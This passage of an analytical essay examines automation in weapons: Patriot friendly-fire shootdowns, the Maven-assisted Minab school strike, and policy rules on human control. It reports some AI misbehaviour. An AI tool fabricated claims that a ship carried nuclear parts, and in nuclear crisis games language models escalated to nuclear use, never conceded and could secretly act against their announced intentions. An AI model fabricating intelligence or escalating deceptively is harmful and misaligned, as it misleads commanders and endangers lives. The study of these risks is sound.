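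A drone with terminal guidance is in a small way a fail-deadly weapon, because it continues its attack after losing its radio signal, whereas the teletank stopped.

Steering seems to be automatic far more often than the choice of target. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication"), reports that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. If so, it is closer to the Granit than to the P-15, because its crew would choose an area rather than a particular target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees the war as pushing weapons in this direction.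 Jamming doesn't make that inevitable, because both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target.

The evidence on hit rates is thin. It consists of estimates from a war zone, where nobody runs controlled trials and manufacturers have products to sell. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's video-guided drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that automatic guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

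They also measure whether a drone hits the object its pilot marked. Finding the object is harder to automate. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The P-15 had the opposite problem in 1973, when it homed in on decoys.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies an object by its speed, height and path, and by whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe challenge. The crew can approve each shot or, in automatic mode, only supervise and step in to stop one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and targeted a third within eleven days.

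On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery itself. The crew challenged the aircraft electronically and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

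A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on types from all over the world, when it could have been limited to those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

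The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, warned that a radar was tracking him, fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot, near Karbala. According to later accounts by American specialists, his F/A-18 was shot down after a precaution failed. Since the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that the software could not fire by itself, even in automatic mode. Then a false ballistic-missile track appeared, probably because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other, and a commander ordered the launchers to be ready in case they were needed. Because the software was still in automatic mode, it could now fire at the false track without further human action.

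A Pentagon advisory panel later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the 11 objects they fired at were on their own side. Yet two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is only about one error in 20,000, although the true rate was worse because many of those flights never came near a Patriot. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that even a low error rate made them a large share of the targets. Likewise, most alarms from warning systems are false because real attacks are much rarer than harmless events.

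For the same reason, the comparison with Moscow's defences holds only in part. The A-135 also classifies objects by their path, but no friendly aircraft approaches Moscow from space. American commanders used a similar rule where many of their own jets were flying, without the narrow limits that made it tolerable at Moscow. The S-200 crew in Crimea had made a related mistake when they fired across an air route that was open to traffic.

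Newer equipment has not ended such errors. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. New Lines Magazine recalls this in an article on a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, and asks whether a crew, its software or both failed to recognise a friendly signal in the Kuwaiti case.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, recommends targets and has no weapons of its own. It grew out of a Pentagon computer vision project, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment. Its main functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them, and assessing the damage (Defense One, 2026). People approve the strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel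 hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

One of the targets on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157, and Iranian state media reported 182. President Trump has said he does not think the United States struck the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but American officials have told reporters that it did. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

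The first explanation from officials was ordinary human error. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, who said the compound, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had probably been on a list that analysts had built up over decades. Satellite pictures showed the school's new walls and separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) likewise describes the basic problem as a military record that had not been updated after the site changed.

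A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine cites reports that an analyst questioned the target as early as 2019, but reviewers kept confirming it as valid.

Later accounts gave software a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the evidence.

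These explanations are compatible. People probably put the error into the record years before the war, and Maven then passed it on as part of a very long list. An official quoted by KEYT similarly said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The school might have been bombed in a slower war too, but someone would have had more time to check.

Speed alone doesn't explain the lack of checking, though. If a team needed ten minutes to compare each target with recent pictures and a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Seven teams working around the clock could finish in a day, and the American military could have staffed them.

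The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's finding that the targeting platform had automatic alerts telling staff to recheck old intelligence, and that staff bypassed them for "expediency". If this is right, Minab is a poor example of automation bias, at least at that step. Bypassing the alerts is closer to what happened on the *Stark*, where an operator had silenced an alarm. The outdated record also resembles the *Vincennes* case, where the crew kept an early label despite evidence against it.

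### A closer match for RYaN

RYaN's managers worried about what an enemy intended, while Maven mostly deals with where things are, so a better comparison with RYaN is an incident from the spring of 2026. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays the story from CNN. An American special operations analyst used AI to work out what a Chinese ship near the Middle East was carrying. The AI's answer, parts that could help make a nuclear weapon, was entirely false, but it went into the analyst's report. The military sent up aircraft and was preparing to board the ship before anyone found the mistake.

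The KGB's London officers had also passed on weak material without naming its source, and the American commanders presumably could not tell which sentence had come from a language model. The American error was worse because the KGB's reports on blood drives were mostly true and nobody has traced a military order to them. But the claim that the incident "almost started a war" comes from a single unnamed source, and boarding one ship would have left both governments several chances to stop.

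### Language models in nuclear crisis games

No Soviet machine recommended a course of action in words, so the best evidence about machines that do comes from experiments. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

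| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 of the 42 seats, so the last column represents none, one and two cases. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the game's random "accidents" raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model made a concession in any game, even a symbolic one.

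GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result should worry anyone who favours using a machine on the grounds that the time to decide is short.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice instead of having them compete. They gave the models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. The models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of responses,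 but chose to use nuclear force in under 2 per cent.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options about three times as often when the country was North Korea as when it was the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that real differences in doctrine might justify some of this. They also cite an experiment, apparently the one in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

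The gap between under 2 per cent and 64 to 86 per cent is too large to put down to the choice of models. The models in Payne's study were competing to win over many turns, with plenty of opportunities to escalate, while those in the study by Jensen and colleagues answered one question. So neither figure predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, and neither study had human players for comparison. The instability of the models' advice matters more than the averages, because Petrov knew Oko's faults from seeing them recur, and an officer cannot learn a model's faults that way if its advice changes each time he asks.

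### Rules that nobody wrote

Drozd fired at objects moving at 70 to 700 metres a second because an engineer had set that range. A drone that recognises tanks learns to do so from examples instead of following a rule someone wrote. Developers show a program many labelled pictures, and training adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output matches the labels. The trained program can pick out a tank at angles no engineer thought of. But if it mistakes a tractor for a tank, the developers have no line of code to correct, so they add pictures of tractors and train it again, which may change how it handles something else.

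An image-recognition system's accuracy also depends on how closely the battlefield resembles its training pictures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The averages are surely out of date, but the drop is more useful because it shows that a test in good weather is a poor guide to performance in a snowstorm. Radar and infrared sensors also performed badly in some conditions, as Oko's did when sunlight reached them at the wrong angle, but engineers could usually use physics to work out why.

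Frequent updates make testing harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that a program makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a serious error. Each update changes the program, so strictly they should start again. The P-15 crews of 1973 did not have this problem, but their missile's seeker kept the same weaknesses for years while an Israeli engineer worked out how to exploit them. A drone maker today can respond to a new decoy in weeks.

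Mass production increases the number of errors even if the error rate stays the same. Missile boat crews fired about 70 P-15s in the actions of 1967 to 1973. If one attack in 1,000 hits the wrong object, 70 attacks will probably produce no errors, while a million drone attacks will produce about 1,000. But an army that uses cheap weapons can also record thousands of attacks and measure its error rate, which the Soviet navy could never do for the Granit.

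### When automated systems react to each other

Two programs can each work as intended and still produce a bad result together. In 2011 one Amazon bookseller's software priced a textbook on flies at 0.9983 times a competitor's price. The competitor's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached nearly $23.7 million before anyone noticed.

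Weapons could get into the same kind of loop. If each side's air-defence software set its readiness one step above the other side's, the first false track would take both to the highest level as fast as their sensors could detect each change. During Able Archer, Soviet forces raised their readiness over days, and General Perroots had time to advise against matching them. The F-16 pilot over Iraq who fired at his own army had only seconds after his warning receiver sounded.

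Testing how hostile automated systems would interact is difficult because it requires the enemy's software. Each side can test its machines against a guess at that software, but the other side may update it at any time. Simulated crises hint at what might happen. In Payne's games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and a player could not prove that an accidental escalation had been an accident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. But there is no well-documented case of two hostile automated systems driving each other into a battle, so the danger is plausible but still unmeasured.

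### The case for better identification

Modern systems might nevertheless kill fewer people by mistake. A P-15 could not tell a destroyer from a freighter, but a modern seeker with a good camera often could. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures of every target on a list, and that even an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder reports that targeting specialists have proposed a similar automatic check of each target against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing the conflicts. American commanders in the region have since expanded their use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

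Using Maven and human analysts together could catch more errors. In the 2024 figures, the analysts are wrong 16 per cent of the time and the software 40 per cent, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 6.4 per cent of the time. A commander could recheck the cases where they disagreed. In practice, good camouflage fools both, so their errors overlap and the gain would be smaller. It would shrink further if commanders treated disagreements as delays to get around, as staff apparently treated the alerts before Minab.

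Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so do not get them. He also thought the greatest risk was that nobody "checks the answer afterwards". He seems right. There is a strong case that the technology can improve identification, but a much weaker one that armies have used it that way so far.

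### Which lessons survive

Limits on place and time carry over best to today's weapons, because they do not depend on how a machine recognises its target. A drone that can attack only inside a marked area, for ten minutes, is unlikely to hit a school five kilometres away, even if its software would mistake the school for a target. But the drone needs a reliable way to find its own position, and jamming can prevent that. A rule that ends the attack when the marked object disappears from view would also help, much as a timer on the S-200 missile might have saved flight 1812.

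A second sensor is still a useful check on the first, provided it works differently. Two vision programs trained on the same pictures are likely to make the same mistakes, so a camera and a radar make a better pair than two cameras. The lesson of RYaN, that people feed a system the information their superiors reward, applies unchanged.

Other lessons apply less well today. The sinking of merchant ships off Karachi is a weaker warning about modern seekers, because many of them respond to more than the strength of an echo. Jamming and chaff worked in 1973, but that is less reassuring against a weapon whose makers can change its software within weeks. Engineers corrected Oko after it made a mistake, but a trained program is much harder to correct.

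Some of the Soviet experience hardly applies to drones. The Soviet Union could keep Perimeter switched off and the A-135's interceptors without warheads because it expected never to use them, but Ukraine and Russia use drones every day. The argument that Perimeter calmed leaders by guaranteeing retaliation doesn't apply to drones either, because no single drone attack threatens to destroy a state's ability to respond. That argument could become relevant again if a government let AI assess a nuclear attack. Officers would then face a difficulty that Soviet officers never had, because a language model can produce a fluent argument that a false alarm is real, whereas Oko showed Petrov one word on a red screen.

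## Rules on human control, tested against the Soviet cases

Governments mostly agree in public that people should stay in control of weapons, especially nuclear ones, but they disagree about what control means. The Soviet systems are a good test of the wording of their rules, because officials drafted most of it decades later with other machines in mind, and a rule that would have allowed all the Soviet systems probably doesn't forbid much.

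### What the rules and pledges require

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not ban autonomous weapons or require manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the appropriate level of judgement can vary between functions of one weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases.

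The Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated directive that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required by early September. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned about the risks of a rapid revision that cut testing or curtailed human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee wants to write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but does not describe what human judgement would look like.

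The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon counts as unpredictable if its operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

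States have made separate pledges about nuclear decisions, none of them legally binding. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American nuclear policy review of that year applied this to decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a narrower pledge.

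The newest understanding is the vaguest. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

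### The Granit: a crew that does not pick the ship

Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A Granit crew that fired at a reported carrier group had selected a flotilla, so the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the senior review, even if the missiles chose which ship to hit. The Congressional Research Service treats "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" as the same category, so the Granit would also count as having a human in the loop.

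This classification depends on how recent the crew's information was. Suppose a satellite report was half an hour old at launch and the missiles flew for ten minutes. A group of ships moving at 30 knots could be 37 km from its reported position by the time they arrived. If the missiles then searched for the group and attacked the largest ship they found, the crew had in effect ordered an attack on a type of ship. Under the directive, a type of target does not count as a specific group, so this launch looks like the use of an autonomous weapon, even though the crew did the same things as before.

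A more useful clause in the directive requires a weapon to break off its attack or get further instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its operators intended. The S-200 missile that hit flight 1812 would have violated this rule, since it flew on for minutes after its target drone was gone. The Granit could not request instructions either, and it is unclear whether it broke off if it found no target where one was expected.

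The ICRC's prohibition on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. A Granit crew could not predict which ship the missiles would hit, which matters a great deal if a tanker is nearby but less if every ship within reach is an enemy warship. The proposed limits on area and situation fit the problem better because they could become orders a captain can follow, such as not to fire near a shipping lane or on a report more than ten minutes old.

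### Perimeter: a crew whose duty is to launch

The American definition of an autonomous weapon is about selecting targets, so it hardly applies to Perimeter. Planners had presumably assigned targets to the Soviet missiles long in advance. The fully automatic trigger that Surikov described would have made the most important decision, whether to fire at all. But it would not have selected targets, so one could argue that even this trigger would not have made Perimeter an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

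The pledge by the United States, Britain and France is stricter, mainly because it includes "executing". A strict reading would allow the American command rockets, because crews still had to carry out the orders they sent, but would rule out Perimeter's. A looser reading would accept a single officer in a bunker as enough human control. Perimeter would also be hard to reconcile with the American promise about ending nuclear use, because probably nobody could have stopped it once its rockets were broadcasting.

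Perimeter would easily meet Bessent's standard. The rejected version with a timer would also meet it, because a leader had to switch it on and was therefore "involved".

The crew in the bunker would satisfy almost any rule that required only a human in the loop. But if their duty was to launch and they always obeyed, engineers could replace them with a switch without changing the outcome.

### Oko: a system that fires nothing

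The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not have covered Oko. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Under that proposal, a warning satellite could fall under the rules for the weapons it alerts. Neither the Senate bill's ban on letting AI decide about nuclear use nor the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi would have applied, because both cover only the decision itself, which Oko did not make.

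Only the nuclear pledge that mentions "informing" clearly covers Oko. A reasonable reading is that a person must assess a warning before it can influence a launch decision. The pledge cannot require people to do all the work of informing a leader, since no officer could run Oko's 28 or 29 checks by hand while missiles were in flight. Petrov made such an assessment, though the generals may have seen the false warning before they heard his opinion.

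### Time, information and authority to refuse

A stronger rule would require that the person has time to think, has some information from a source other than the machine, and may refuse. The American directive partly covers information by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show what the system will do and what the operator must do. These help operators understand the machine, but operators also need a way to find out when it is wrong.

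| Person | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Under five minutes | Colleagues watching for missiles; his own knowledge of Oko's faults | Yes, he could report a malfunction |
| SAC duty officer, June 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data showing no missiles | No, he had to alert the bombers |
| Granit crew | Depends on the age of the report | Usually none beyond the report | Yes, until launch |
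| Perimeter bunker crew | Unknown | Probably none, with the line to the General Staff dead | Unclear |
| Drozd tank commander | About a second per shot | What he could see around the tank | Only by switching the system off beforehand |

These tests show only whether a person's judgement could make a difference, so passing them doesn't guarantee a good decision. The captain of the *Vincennes* had the authority to hold fire, and there was correct data aboard his ship, but he still shot down an airliner.

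Armed forces could measure whether human control catches errors. Suppose that instructors run 100 launch drills and plant false data in half of them. A crew that launches every time catches no errors. A crew that refuses to launch in 40 of the 50 false cases and two of the 50 genuine ones prevents 80 per cent of the mistaken launches and loses 4 per cent of the justified ones. Soviet exercises apparently provided some evidence of this kind when officers phoned headquarters to confirm their launch orders.

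### The objection that people are too slow

Military planners object that a person who must approve each shot will often be too late. This is true for a system like Drozd, but neither the American directive nor the ICRC demands such approval. The directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review if they protect crewed vehicles or bases from sudden attacks, target objects rather than people, and are supervised by an operator. Drozd might not qualify, because under the directive a supervising operator should be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and a tank commander's only real control was the decision to switch the system on. Limits on place and duration can govern that decision.

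The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications fail, but a rule requiring constant contact would let an enemy disable them by jamming. One answer is to require contact only when a weapon needs to go beyond the time or area originally set for it. Some attacks would then end early, which is tolerable for a drone.

It would not be tolerable for Perimeter, whose purpose was to work after contact had failed. Giving its crew authority to refuse also has a drawback, because an enemy might hope that they would refuse. But their orders could have allowed refusal only in specified cases, such as a single explosion with no sign of others. An enemy planning to destroy the Soviet Union with hundreds of warheads could not have counted on that exception.

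### Checking what software does

A harder objection is that governments cannot check whether a rival keeps its promises about software. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and methods for working out what happens inside a trained program cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

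The Soviet military used versions of both missiles as command rockets. An inspector with a neutron detector could have confirmed that a command rocket carried no warhead, but could not have determined whether anyone in a bunker had to act before it took off. Modern weapons pose the same difficulty. Whether a weapon needs an operator's approval may depend, as it does with the Altius drone, on a software setting or a standing order, and an army could change either after the inspectors had left.

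Some limits are easier to check because they are physical. Inspectors can see whether warheads are stored away from their missiles, and a drone with a small battery cannot search for hours. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which governments share information without agreeing to limits. These are weaker than inspections but may be more realistic. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and governments without a treaty for counting each other's warheads are unlikely to let each other inspect their software.

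Rules can be useful even when compliance can't be verified. The ICRC points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries adopted before the weapons were widely used. That treaty has no inspections, though a blinded soldier is much better evidence of a violation than a missing human approval step. States may also want limits for their own safety. If Surikov and Yarynich are right, the Soviet high command rejected fully automatic retaliation even though no treaty required it to.

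### Geneva, November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, before the countries decide whether to make it legally binding. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to begin treaty negotiations to Russia, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States, which wanted voluntary norms.

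Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence. The first claim is partly right, and the ICRC accepts that current law restricts autonomous weapons. But the law already protected neutral merchant ships in 1971, and that did not prevent the loss of the *Venus Challenger*. General duties of care don't specify how old a target report may be or when a missile must break off its attack. New rules could specify both, which would help even an army that fully intended to obey existing law.

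Whatever the experts write will probably not apply to Perimeter, since the convention covers conventional weapons. Russia or the United States could also block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, but neither country has joined that treaty.
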